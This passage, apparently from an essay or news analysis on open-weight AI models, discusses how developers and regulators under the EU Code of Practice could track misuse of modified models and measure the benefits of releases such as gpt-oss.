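That explains only some of the difference. Developers could count the altered versions of their models on public sites, ask the companies that host the models for figures, and search known malware for signs that the models were used. The EU's Code of Practice suggests similar checks. Bengio and colleagues note that its signatories, including Amazon, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, have also promised to track serious incidents and report them to the regulator, the AI Office. The public may never see those reports. Meta didn't sign the code. It is also unclear who is responsible for a model that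 someone other than its developer has modified, so each company involved may expect another to report.

The benefits would be easier to check than the harms, because the people who benefit have no reason to hide. OpenAI could ask its three launch partners for gpt-oss whether they still use the model, what they do with it, and what they would have used if OpenAI had kept the weights private. Three partners would be a small sample, but download counts don't show what users would have chosen instead.
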